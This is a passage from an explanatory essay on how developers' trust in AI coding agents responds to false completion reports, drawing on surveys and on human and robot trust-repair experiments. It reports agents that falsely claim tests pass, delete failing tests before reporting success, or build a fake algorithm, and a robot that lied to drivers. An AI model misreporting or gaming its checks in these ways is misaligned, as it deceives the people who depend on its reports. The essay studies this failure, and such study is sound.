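If some of the difference is real, one possible reason is learning. A developer who has been misled by a false test report may now save the output and glance at it, which takes a minute. The next false report does her very little harm, so she is right to call it less serious and to keep delegating. The remedies people described support this reading to some extent. Those who had experienced a failure more often proposed practical steps, such as changing their instructions or checking by hand, while those who had only imagined one leaned towards changing the agent's permissions. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for more research on the people who use coding agents, similarly describes trust in these tools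 as something users keep adjusting through repeated checking.

Another possible reason is habituation, in which people get used to a failure without getting better at handling it. One participant threw away everything the agent had changed, redid the fix alone, and still called the failure "slightly serious". Another participant left an overbuilt change unused and rated the failure "not at all serious". Mittal and colleagues remark that such ratings do not reflect the work people describe. Habituation would explain the low ratings, but the ease of discarding a change, which takes seconds in ordinary version-control software, would also explain them.

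To tell learning from habituation, researchers would need to know whether developers keep checking the agent's work as its failures come to seem less serious. A developer who has learned will still look at the test output after her tenth false report, even though it no longer upsets her, while a habituated developer will have stopped looking, which would be a relapse if the agent were no more reliable. The survey recorded whether people had met a failure "once or twice", "several times" or "many times", which could show whether severity ratings fall with repetition, but the main comparison combines the three answers. Even a clear decline would be consistent with both learning and habituation unless researchers also measured checking.

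The sample may also leave out people who quit. Everyone in the survey had kept using agents, most of them daily, and anyone driven away for good by a false report would not have answered a recruitment notice for heavy users. The survey does account for the possibility that those who stay are just more tolerant, because the same 73 people rated both the failures they had lived through and the ones they had imagined, and the statistical model allowed for some people giving higher ratings in general. But the worst incidents may have made people quit, so that the survey only captured experienced failures that hadn't.

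People who quit and so missed the survey could explain the whole gap only if there were a fair number of them. Suppose those who stayed gave an average of 4 for willingness to delegate again, and those who quit would have given 1. If 29% of everyone who had experienced a failure had quit, adding them back would lower the average by 0.87 points, which is the whole gap. A 29% quit rate is high for a single bad experience at work, where an employer may expect people to use the tool. It is more plausible for a consumer product such as Instinct, given how many people drop off in the first month. A smaller number of quitters could still account for part of the gap.

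The survey supports the limited conclusion that, among people who keep using agents, having experienced a failure is associated with willingness to continue, and at least some of these people have changed how they work. It provides much weaker evidence about how a typical user reacts to catching an agent in a falsehood. A better study would follow a group of new users from their first session and ask those who leave why they left.

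### Checking by hand

The remedies people chose depended on what went wrong. Changing the instructions was the most common, making up 36% of the remedies experienced users proposed. After an agent overstepped its authority, people wanted to change its permissions. After an agent misrepresented something or passed a test without doing the real task, they turned to checking its output by hand. Mittal and colleagues take this as a sign that such failures affect trust.

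Checking the work also fits the problem better than the alternatives, because it works even if the agent's next report is false. Restricting permissions does not make an agent's reports accurate. A new instruction such as "never say the tests pass unless you ran them all" depends on the agent following it, and ignoring explicit constraints was the most common complaint in the session logs. The evidence is thin, though. Each kind of misrepresentation had 14 to 17 raters, about 60 ratings in all, and only some came from people who had experienced it. The question also asked about changes that people "made, or would make", so the answers mix actual changes with hypothetical ones.

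Whether the checking is appropriate depends on how much people check. The participant who discarded the agent's changes now always reviews the changed lines before committing them, instead of relying on the agent's summary. For a small fix, this takes a minute or two and is easily worth it. For a change that takes half an hour to read, reading every line is worthwhile only above the 25% threshold in the earlier table, so always reading everything can be an overcorrection. One Reddit user described watching most of the agent's actions, which made the work take several times longer than doing it alone. If a task really needs that much supervision, it makes sense not to delegate it. Tools that check reports automatically could make checking worthwhile in more cases by reducing the time it takes.

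### Low trust alongside heavy use

Larger surveys show the same combination of doubt and continued use. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% a year earlier, while the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 87% had concerns about the accuracy of information from AI agents.

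Stack Overflow published the 2026 edition on October 6, with 30,903 responses. Nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026). The "nearly half" figure is not evidence of a recovery from the 33% of 2025, because it applies only when respondents can verify the work. It does suggest that many developers' trust depends on whether they can check, which is close to what appropriate reliance requires.

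Doubt doesn't always lead people to check, though. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-review software, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. Sonar has an interest in alarming people about unchecked code, and the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Seeing one bug is reason enough not to "fully" trust the code, and the 52% who don't always check would include a developer who checks nine changes out of ten as well as one who never checks. Effort is part of the reason people skip checks. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* adds that 38% of those surveyed found AI-generated code harder to review than their colleagues' code.

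The Stack Overflow surveys include some people who do not use AI, whom Mittal and colleagues excluded by design. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of respondents used no AI tools in 2026. In 2025, 16.2% said they never used them, and another 5.3% did not yet use them but planned to. If many developers had quit after bad experiences, the share of non-users should have grown, and it apparently did not. But respondents volunteer for the survey, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers in general. The 17.2% also includes both people who never started and people who gave up, and new users could have replaced those who quit.

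## Broken promises and lies between people: the money-game experiment

When a developer finds that "All tests pass" was false, she learns at the same moment that the code is broken and that the report was wrong, so session logs can't show whether the false report does lasting harm of its own. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the effect of lying from the effect of bad behavior in an experiment on trust between people. Every participant had a partner who behaved selfishly, and half had a partner who also lied about it beforehand.

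### The game and the messages

The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. (Participants rarely used a third option, taking $3 and leaving $3.) If passed, the $6 tripled to $18, and the partner then chose to return $18, $12, $9, $6 or nothing, so passing the money required trust. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid participants what they had earned in it.

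The partner was a script that returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Participants learned after each round what the partner had chosen, even if they had kept their $6, so everyone saw the same choices, and only the handwritten messages differed.

Half of the participants received a false promise before each of the first two rounds, first "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you" and then "I'll really return $12 this time". The other half received a form showing that the partner had chosen not to write. Before round 3, participants in each half got no message, a promise to "always return $9 every round, including the last one", an apology, or both the promise and the apology. The apology began "I really screwed up" and expressed regret for taking so much money, but did not mention the false messages.

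Schweitzer and colleagues measured trust by whether participants passed the money and by how they rated their trust in the partner on a seven-point scale. The two measures agreed closely, and only 24 of the 262 participants ever rated their trust higher in a round when they took the money than in one when they passed it. Trust and reliance rarely match so well among developers, but the game had no deadlines, and trusting the partner took no more effort than distrusting them.

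### Recovery with and without lies

The lies worked at first. The participants' average earnings imply that those who had received false promises passed the money 66% of the time in rounds 1 and 2, compared with 45% for the rest. The earnings also imply these passing rates for rounds 3 to 6, when the partner was returning $9 every time:

| Message before round 3 | No earlier lies | Two earlier lies |
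|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% |

Participants who had seen selfish behaviour without lies soon trusted the partner again, even if the partner never wrote to them. Those who had also read lies regained much less trust, whatever the partner did next.

Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the passing decisions, which gives the effect of each message by round. The table shows the difference in passing, in percentage points, compared with participants who had the same history but did not get that message:

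| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Projected long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lies | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise after two lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The lies made no difference in round 3, right after the two selfish rounds. In later rounds, participants who had read lies responded more slowly to the partner's fair behaviour than those who had not. A study that measured trust only once, just after the discovery, would have missed the damage.

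A promise restored trust at once if the partner had not lied before. By round 6 the promise no longer made a significant difference, because fair behaviour alone had restored trust to a similar level. After two lies, the promise did very little in round 3. This is reasonable, because both of the partner's earlier messages had been false, and one had already assured the recipient that things would "really" be different this time.

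The apology on its own had no significant effect, but the experiment was a poor test of it. Schweitzer and colleagues ran the two apology-only groups at a different time from the others. Before any messages were sent, the apology-only group without lies passed 32% of the time in rounds 1 and 2, compared with 45% for the group that never got a message. The model accounts for some people being more trusting than others, which should correct for part of this difference. The apology also contained no explanation and no offer to make up the loss. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a fuller apology, or one that addressed the lies, might have worked.

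### How lasting the damage was

The experiment supports a weaker claim than Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". Participants saw only four fair rounds before the last one, and the long-run figures come from extending the model's curves. The model projects that 52% of those who had received lies and no later message would pass in the long run, compared with 89% of those who had received no messages at all. The estimated gap is 37 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 70.

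The lies also led people to pass more often early on, so those who believed them lost their $6 more often. Some of the later distrust may come from those extra losses. Participants who passed early, and so lost money, tended to be more trusting later, which suggests the losses are not the main cause of the distrust. But the pattern could also arise because some people are more trusting by nature.

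The participants who stayed wary were not clearly overcorrecting. Their partner had in fact reformed, so each refusal in a fair round cost them $3, but they couldn't know this in advance. Passing the $6 makes money on average only if the chance of getting $9 back, rather than nothing, is above two-thirds. The partner had returned $9 in three of the five rounds before round 6, and in four of the six before round 7, which is exactly two-thirds. Someone who only counted rounds therefore had no financial reason to pass at any point in the game. Those who did pass were giving more weight to recent behaviour, or to a promise. Continued distrust after 50 fair rounds would be a much clearer case of overcorrection, but the game did not run that long.

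Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the game also made recovery easier than usual. Participants saw the partner's fair choices even when they refused to pass, whereas someone who ends a relationship sees no later good behaviour. A developer who stops using an agent likewise sees none of its later reports. If she keeps using it without checking, she sees the reports but doesn't find out whether they are true, so even an honest record can't restore her trust unless someone checks it.

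### Apologising and denying

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether the best response depends on the kind of violation. They asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. The recruiter said the candidate's former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version, she had not known the tax code well enough (a competence violation). In the other, she had done it on purpose (an integrity violation). The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

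When the candidate was accused of deliberate misconduct, denial worked better than apology. Participants rated her integrity at 4.39 out of 7 after a denial and 2.73 after an apology, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Their willingness to hire her was 4.45 after a denial and 3.57 after an apology, a gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. When she was accused of ignorance, apology worked better for her integrity rating, which was 5.32 after an apology and 4.27 after a denial, but it made little difference to willingness to hire her (4.56 compared with 4.22).

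The match between violation and response affected what participants thought of her character far more than what they would do. It explained about 19% of the variation in integrity ratings, 4% in hiring and 2% in the responsibilities they would give her. It had no significant effect on her competence ratings or on a general measure of participants' willingness to take risks with her.

The participants also had no way of knowing whether the accusation was true. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 444 students, who also read a ruling on the case from the state accountancy board. These are the average ratings when the board found her guilty:

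| What she did | Her response before the ruling | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a mistake | Apologised | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Made a mistake | Denied it | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Did it on purpose | Apologised | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Did it on purpose | Denied it | 2.72 | 2.82 |

The second row is the closest to a false completion report. Someone makes an innocent error and gives a false account of her work, and a record later proves her wrong. Her denial turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. Participants rated her integrity as low as that of someone who had admitted to deliberate wrongdoing, while their ratings of her competence were almost the same as after an apology (4.10 compared with 4.30).

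These results don't support the advice to deny integrity violations when someone can later check the facts. Kim and colleagues worry that people punish false denials too lightly, because denying deliberate misconduct did not lower the guilty candidate's integrity ratings. But it lowered willingness to hire her by 1.25 points, which seems a substantial penalty. An agent's claims about its tests are usually easy to disprove, so a false denial is a poor choice even if the only goal is to keep the user's trust.

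Participants in both studies judged a stranger on video and had nothing at stake. The candidate's apology also included a promise not to repeat the error. In the money game, a promise helped but an apology alone did not, so some of the benefit that Kim and colleagues credit to the apology may come from the promise.

### Why a lie says more than a mistake

Kim and colleagues explain their results with Reeder and Brewer's 1979 model. According to the model, people assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, while an unskilled person can only perform badly. One success is therefore strong evidence of skill, and one failure is weak evidence against it. By contrast, people expect an honest person to be honest in every situation, and a dishonest person to be honest when it pays or when someone is watching. One lie is therefore strong evidence of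 dishonesty, while one honest act is weak evidence of honesty.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that an accountant is honest. She believes that honest accountants falsify one return in 100 and dishonest ones falsify 30 in 100. If she finds one falsified return, her confidence should drop to 23%. Each honest return after that raises it only slightly, because she expects even dishonest accountants to file honest returns 70% of the time. It takes ten honest returns in a row to bring her back to 90%.

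Now suppose she is 90% sure that the accountant is skilled, and that skilled accountants make mistakes on 10% of returns and unskilled ones on 40%. One mistake lowers her confidence to 69%. One correct return on a very hard case, which 50% of skilled accountants but only 2% of unskilled ones would get right, then raises it to 98%, higher than before the mistake.

This explains why denial can work better than apology when the facts are unclear. Admitting to a mistake does little damage, since one mistake reveals little about a person and the promise to do better is believable. Admitting to a lie confirms the most damaging fact about the person, and no promise can offset that quickly. This also fits the slow recovery in the money game, where a dishonest partner might also have played each fair round the same way. It doesn't explain why the lies made no difference in round 3. Perhaps taking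 everything twice had already lowered trust so far that the lies could not lower it further.

### Support from other studies

Other experiments have also found that apology works better after competence violations and denial after integrity violations. One of them, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), tested a third response, reticence, in which the accused person neither confirms nor denies the allegation. According to Fuoli, experiments on trust between people have consistently found that apologising sometimes damages trust more than denying does. But the studies cited for this, from 2004, 2007 and 2013, all have Kim or Ferrin as first author, so they are not independent replications.

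Results on apology alone are less consistent. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge a 1999 experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation in a repeated game. Bottom and colleagues later found that acknowledging a selfish act worked better than denying it after short interactions but worse after longer ones. Kim and colleagues expect their results to hold in longer relationships, but both their studies involved a single encounter with a stranger.

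The evidence on companies applies more closely to an agent's maker. Fuoli notes that research on crisis communication has generally treated apology as the best way to restore a company's image. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared customers' reactions to six approaches after competence and integrity violations and found apology and denial most effective. A company that denies its agent made a false report takes the same risk as the job candidate, because the user may have a log of the report.

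Some studies suggest that the asymmetry between ability and honesty is less consistent than Reeder and Brewer's model implies. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, published in a PLOS journal, reports that the asymmetry runs in the positive direction when the information about someone's morality is moderate rather than extreme. People seem to expect a fairly decent person to behave badly sometimes, so a small falsehood may do less damage than outright fraud. False completion reports also vary in severity, from a miscounted to-do list to invented test results.

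An impression of dishonesty may also spread to judgments of ability. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) examined this in four experiments with 1,418 people, and its title suggests that people who seem immoral also seem less able. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, the accusation of deliberate misconduct lowered the candidate's competence rating from 5.57 to 3.68, measured before she responded. But the accusation of ignorance lowered her integrity rating by almost as much, from 5.32 to 3.51, so the effect ran in both directions. A developer who decides that an agent lied about its tests may therefore start to doubt its code too, even if the code has been good.

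### When the results carry over to agents

The damage from lies carries over to AI agents only if the user believes the agent lied. Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, and in their game, a partner who wrote "I'll return $12" and then returned nothing was unlikely to have made an honest mistake. It is usually less clear whether an agent's false report was intentional, and even a full session log often doesn't reveal the cause.

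If a developer treats the false report as a competence violation, she is more like the participants who received no lies, and she may return to her earlier reliance on the agent after a few accurate reports. If she treats it as an integrity violation, the experiments predict that her trust will recover more slowly and that promises will help little. This assumes that people judge machines as they judge each other, which needs separate testing.

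The explanation that users hear can therefore matter as much as the false statement. Kim and colleagues point out that the tax return was the same in all their conditions, and only the explanation of the error differed. Replit's spokesperson blamed "hallucinations", which suggested a failure of competence. That may well have been accurate, but trust also returns most easily when users accept this kind of explanation, so an agent's maker has an incentive to offer it whether or not it is true.

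The party whose character the lie reveals must also persist. Participants in the game knew they would face the same partner throughout, so a lie in round 1 was evidence about round 6. With an agent, it isn't obvious who that partner is, because the maker can replace the underlying model overnight and a new session may start without any record of the last one. If the maker replaces the model on Tuesday, a false report on Monday is weaker evidence about Wednesday's reports, although the agent's instructions and the maker's commercial pressures may be unchanged. If nothing has changed, Monday's report is good evidence about Wednesday's, and an apology from the agent in between doesn't weaken that evidence.

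The company that makes the agent fits the role better in some ways, because it persists through updates and can make and break promises about the product. But its staff did not write the false report, and a user who calls the company dishonest needs evidence of what it knew, such as a known fault it left unfixed or an advertised check the agent never performs.

In the money game, passing dropped significantly once participants learned that a round would be the last, presumably because they suspected that their partner had been fair only to keep the money coming. A person who has lied may behave well for a long time to rebuild their reputation, and knowing this can reassure the other party somewhat. With an AI agent, the maker has the reputation to rebuild. Ten accurate reports in a row are good evidence that the eleventh will be accurate only if the same model, with the same instructions,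 is doing similar work.

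## Machines that fail and machines that lie: three experiments

Experiments on trust between people suggest that it recovers quickly after a mistake but slowly after a lie. Three further experiments bear on whether this is also true of machines. In the first two, a program or a partner blamed its failures on its limitations or its priorities. The machine lied only in the third. The researchers scripted every message, so they knew the cause of each failure, which users of real agents rarely know.

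### A taxi program that apologised or denied

Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, asked students to play drivers for a ride-sharing company called RideAway. They had ten seconds per trial to choose a customer, and tried to earn as much money and as good a rating as possible. A program called TED ranked the customers by distance and estimated the fares. Quinn also had participants watch a second panel for the call sign "MASON", to make them busy enough to need TED.

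Each participant completed two blocks of 200 trials, and TED failed on 40 trials in each block. After each failure, the participant lost the fare and saw a message explaining why TED had failed. In one block, the failures were competence violations, such as missing a traffic jam. In the other, TED had given the customer to another driver for reasons such as that driver's better rating. Quinn called these integrity violations, although TED told no lies and was open about putting the company's interests ahead of the driver's.

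About half of the participants received an apology with every failure, and the rest received a denial such as "It was not my fault!" In the integrity block, the denials blamed the company, which had supposedly required TED to choose the other driver. After each block, participants rated their trust in TED from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the 65 people in the analysis:

| Message | Competence failures | Integrity failures |
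|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

After apologies, trust was significantly higher for competence failures than for integrity failures. After denials, trust was higher for integrity failures, but the difference was not significant. The study therefore reproduces Kim and colleagues' finding that the job candidate's apology worked better after a mistake, but not their finding that a denial worked better after deliberate misconduct.

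TED failed equally often in both blocks and every failure cost a fare, so the explanations, not TED's performance, produced the eight-point gap in the apology group. Because p and L were the same in both blocks, under the rule for when a check pays, drivers had no financial reason to rely on TED less in one than in the other. Participants apparently relied on it about equally, rating their own reliance at 74 out of 100 in the competence block and 76 in the integrity block. Neither the type of failure nor the message made a significant difference to these ratings.

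Quinn concludes that apologies repaired trust after competence failures and damaged it after integrity failures, but the experiment can't show either effect. Participants didn't rate their trust before the failures began, and no group saw failures without an apology or denial. Apologies may have helped in both blocks, but more in one than in the other.

Participants also probably did not see the integrity failures as being about integrity. Only the first 20 people answered questions about TED's character, and they rated its integrity almost the same in both blocks (4.33 and 4.28 out of 7). They blamed TED somewhat more for the competence failures. This is a reasonable reaction to a program that sends a luxury car to a customer who asked for one, since the program is doing what the company wants. Trust in TED was highest when the message blamed RideAway. Perhaps people can keep trusting a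 tool while they blame the company behind it, but Quinn did not ask what they thought of RideAway.

Quinn suggests that denial may be the safer choice when nobody can verify why a failure happened. A denial would raise ratings whether or not it was true, so this is poor advice for anyone who wants users to trust a system the right amount.

### One explosion and two explanations

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, put 44 students in a simulated military mission that resembled a first-person video game. The students were scouts ordered to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. Each followed a partner with an explosives sensor, which was a four-legged robot for half of them and a human soldier for the other half. A researcher in the next room secretly steered the robot, while students with the human partner met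 the person steering the soldier.

The partner first guided the student around an explosive. After the partner's second instruction, a bomb went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The partner then gave one of two explanations. In the error version, it said it had failed to advise the student correctly and explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the choice version, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. In both, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Each student did two missions and heard a different explanation in each.

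Students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission:

| Ground for trust | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
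| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that the error explanation repaired all three grounds for trust and the choice explanation repaired only ability. After the error explanation, benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, but ability regained 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost, so "repaired" describes ability less well. Ability regained even less after the choice explanation, which also lowered benevolence by a further half a point.

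Every participant in the study heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a few minutes without another explosion. But this can't account for the difference between the two explanations, because the same amount of time passed in both missions.

Kox and colleagues had expected the error explanation to do little for perceived ability, since a partner with a weak sensor will presumably miss the next explosive too. They suggest that the admission of fault may have worked as an apology. In written answers, some students also separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote of the soldier, "He trusted his device and made decisions based on the info provided to him." Others separated the robot from its sensors, although a robot's sensors are part of the robot. A developer can likewise blame a false test report on the testing tool or an overlong conversation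 and keep her opinion of the agent. This makes sense if she can replace the faulty part, but until she does, the reports will be just as unreliable as before.

The students who lowered their ratings of the partner's benevolence were being reasonable. They had just learned that it had risked their safety to save time, and a partner that has done this once will probably do it again. The partner lost trust by being honest about its reasons, which adds to a maker's incentive to blame technical errors.

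The study provides little evidence about reliance, because the researchers had told students to stay close to the partner and follow its instructions. When asked whether they would take the same partner on another mission, students averaged 3.0 after the error explanation and 2.5 after the choice explanation, not a significant difference.

Students reacted to the robot and the soldier in much the same way. This is some evidence, though not strong, that results about people carry over to machines, because the study had only 22 students per group and could easily have missed a moderate difference, and both partners were characters on a screen. According to Kox and colleagues, earlier studies had found that people judge robots more harshly than humans for errors but less harshly for bad intentions.

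### A robot that lied about the police

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a machine that deceived people on purpose. Participants used a driving simulation in which they had to rush a friend to hospital, and the friend would die if they took too long. A robot assistant in the car reported police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. At the end of the drive, participants learned that there had been no police. The simulation then had them ask the robot why it had given false information, and they received one of five responses:

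| Response | Apologises | Admits deceiving the driver | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apology with admission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emotional apology | Yes, at length | Yes | No |
| Apology with explanation | Yes | Yes | It feared the driver was too upset to drive safely |
| "I am sorry" | Yes | No | No |
| Announcement of arrival | No | No | No |

Twenty people took part in person and 341 online. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of 16 experiments with deceptive robots by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reports that trust fell whichever response people received. With about four people per response, the in-person group was too small to compare the five responses. Online, the bare "I am sorry" differed significantly from the other four.

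Published accounts disagree about the direction of that difference. In a news release, Georgia Tech, where Rogers was a doctoral student, said that the apology without an admission did best at repairing trust. Esposito and colleagues write in the main text of their review that trust was lower after that apology than after the others, but in their summary table they report a difference in how much trust changed, with a lower figure for the apology without an admission. If trust fell in every group, the lower figure means a smaller fall, so the university's account is more likely to be right.

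On that reading, the robot did best when it apologised without saying what for. Rogers said in the release that such an apology exploits people's assumption that false information from a machine is a system error. By this point, participants knew that the warning had been false, but they had no indication that the robot had intended it, so they could still blame a fault. The plain apology with an admission ruled that out and did worse. The announcement of arrival did not rule it out but also did worse, so the apology itself seems to have helped.

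According to the release, the response that gave a reason worked best among those that admitted the deception. This fits the choice explanation in the military study only loosely, because the partner in that study had put the mission ahead of the student's safety, while the robot in the car claimed to have lied for the driver's own good. Giving a reason probably helps when the user approves of it.

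A developer who finds that an agent's test report was false may get a response much like "I am sorry", which gives her no information about whether to believe the next report. If that response restores more of her trust than a full admission would, she will trust the agent more after the less informative response.

The drive also measured how much people relied on the assistant before they knew it had lied. The speed limit was kept by 45% of participants in person and 31% online. Some of the in-person participants explained that they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. For comparison, Esposito and colleagues cite 11% from drives without an assistant. They describe this as the share who exceeded the limit, but it makes sense only as the share who stayed under it, because otherwise the robot's warning would have made more people speed.

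The study doesn't show how many drivers would have obeyed the same robot's next warning, because they drove only once and rated their trust afterward. It also tested only one lie, which was arguably well meant. *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, a doctoral dissertation by Rogers (2024), is about robots that lie for someone else's benefit. A false "All tests pass" doesn't help the developer, so she may be less forgiving than the drivers were.

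### Telling a bug from a choice or a lie

In the experiments, the machine's explanation largely determined what people thought had happened. Users of real agents have to work out what happened from what they see. A 2010 study by Short, Hart and colleagues, which Esposito and colleagues review, suggests what users look at. In it, 73 university students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated. In one version, it changed its hand after seeing the student's. In the other, it played fairly but announced the wrong winner.

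Students who saw the hand change usually decided that the robot was cheating because it wanted to win, and they described it with active verbs. Students who heard the false announcement more often called it a mistake or a fault in the programming. Both tricks gave the robot the same win, so what it gained can't explain the difference. People seem quicker to see an intention behind a machine's actions than behind its words.

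Users may be inclined to treat false completion reports as bugs because the reports consist only of words. An agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that the tests pass has done something closer to a robot changing its hand in rock-paper-scissors, as did the Replit agent when it built a fake algorithm.

People seem to suspect malfunction first in other settings too. In a 2011 study that Esposito and colleagues describe, 24 students played a whack-a-mole game run by a robot that secretly evened out the wins. Players who became suspicious were more likely to say the robot was malfunctioning.

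Malfunction is a less convincing explanation when a machine has broken a promise. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), a robot playing a competitive game promised its opponent that it would not use a certain power-up against them, used it anyway, and then either apologised or denied it. The researchers framed the broken promise as a lack of competence for some of the 82 participants and as a lack of integrity for the others. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot in the game when the broken promise was framed as a lack of integrity and the robot denied it.

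People may also blame someone other than the machine for a deception. Rosero and two colleagues asked almost 500 people to judge scenarios in which robots deceived someone, according to George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025). Participants generally approved of a lie about the outside world, but not of a robot that gave a false impression of its own state. When a robot concealed its abilities or purpose, the closest of the three kinds to a false self-description, participants often blamed other parties.

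People seem to distinguish competence from integrity somewhat differently in machines than in each other. This was one result of an online experiment by Zhang (2021), which collected 743 observations of people's reactions to different technical failures. Theories about how people assign causes explained only part of these reactions, and the type of failure also mattered independently.

Users of coding agents can also look at the pattern of errors over time. A developer would suspect ordinary confusion if an agent's false reports sometimes understated its work and sometimes overstated it, but she might suspect lying if they all made the work look more complete than it was. However, an agent that simply loses track of unfinished steps will also mostly overstate its work, because it leaves those steps out of its reports. She can therefore use a one-sided record to decide which reports to check,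 but not to determine whether the agent lied.

### What the attribution changes

Whether a user's explanation of a falsehood matters more than the falsehood depends on the kind of trust. In the military study, the explosion lowered the partner's ability rating by 1.6 to 1.8 points, while ratings under the two explanations differed by only 0.2, so the failure mattered far more than the reason for it. The explosion lowered the benevolence rating by 0.7 or 0.8 points, but ratings under the two explanations differed by 1.1, so the reason mattered more.

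Other experiments with robots show the same division. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that integrity violations lowered people's moral trust in a robot more, while competence violations affected trust in its performance more. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust in a small humanoid robot fell significantly after a violation, while the change in performance trust was not significant. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, by Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), a violation of moral trust also seemed to make people less willing to work with the robot again.

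A machine that lies about its own mistake can lose a lot of trust and goodwill even when people think no less of its abilities. Esposito and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment with 14 adults in which a robot denied an error and blamed it on the participant. Participants then gave the robot fewer tokens in a trust game and rated it less kind, friendly and responsible, but their ratings of its intelligence did not change significantly. The sample is tiny, but this is one of the few such studies to measure what people did as well as what they said.

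The attribution matters to a developer in practice because it affects how many other reports she doubts. Suppose she receives 100 test reports a week, ten of them at the end of long sessions, and checking one takes 5 minutes. She has found a few false reports, all from long sessions. If she thinks the agent loses track when a session gets long, she will check those ten, which takes 50 minutes. If she thinks it writes whatever will get its work accepted, she will check all 100, which takes more than eight hours.

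If the fault is confined to long sessions, checking everything wastes 450 minutes a week, which is overcorrection. If one in ten of the other 90 reports is also false and each false report loses her 120 minutes, checking only the long sessions saves her 450 minutes but loses her 1,080. On these numbers, she should check everything if she thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that the problem is general.

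A "choice" leads to a different plan again. If the agent skips slow tests because its instructions tell it to finish quickly, the developer can change the instructions or ask which tests it ran. Both remedies assume that the agent will answer truthfully when asked, and someone who thinks it lied would not assume that.

### Whether a machine can have integrity

Some researchers think it's a mistake to talk about a machine's integrity at all. Kox and colleagues report the argument that words such as "benevolence" and "integrity" don't suit robots, because it is debatable whether robots have intentions. They use the words anyway, but hold that AI agents lack intentionality and that an agent's choices reflect how its developers programmed it. Esposito and colleagues go further and argue that a robot can't technically deceive anyone. In their view, it can only be an instrument of deception, and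 its developers are responsible for the consequences.

The argument is stronger for language models than for scripted robots. When a user asks a model why it gave a false report, the model generates a new answer from the conversation so far, and that answer may have no connection to what produced the report. An agent's statement that it panicked, or that it was lazy and deceptive, is therefore poor evidence of a motive. A human lie is informative on the reasoning that a dishonest person stays dishonest. On this view, that reasoning would not apply to a model, because it has no stable intention for a falsehood to reveal. A false report would just be a product error, and the developer should treat it as one.

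The other side can accept all of this and still say that the user has good reason to distrust the agent. A model can have a stable tendency without having an intention, and until its maker changes it, the same kind of task will tend to produce the same kind of false report. A user who has repeatedly seen an agent fail to report gaps, as in the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, can expect another omission without knowing the agent's motives. Mayer and colleagues' test of whether words match actions doesn't depend on motives either.

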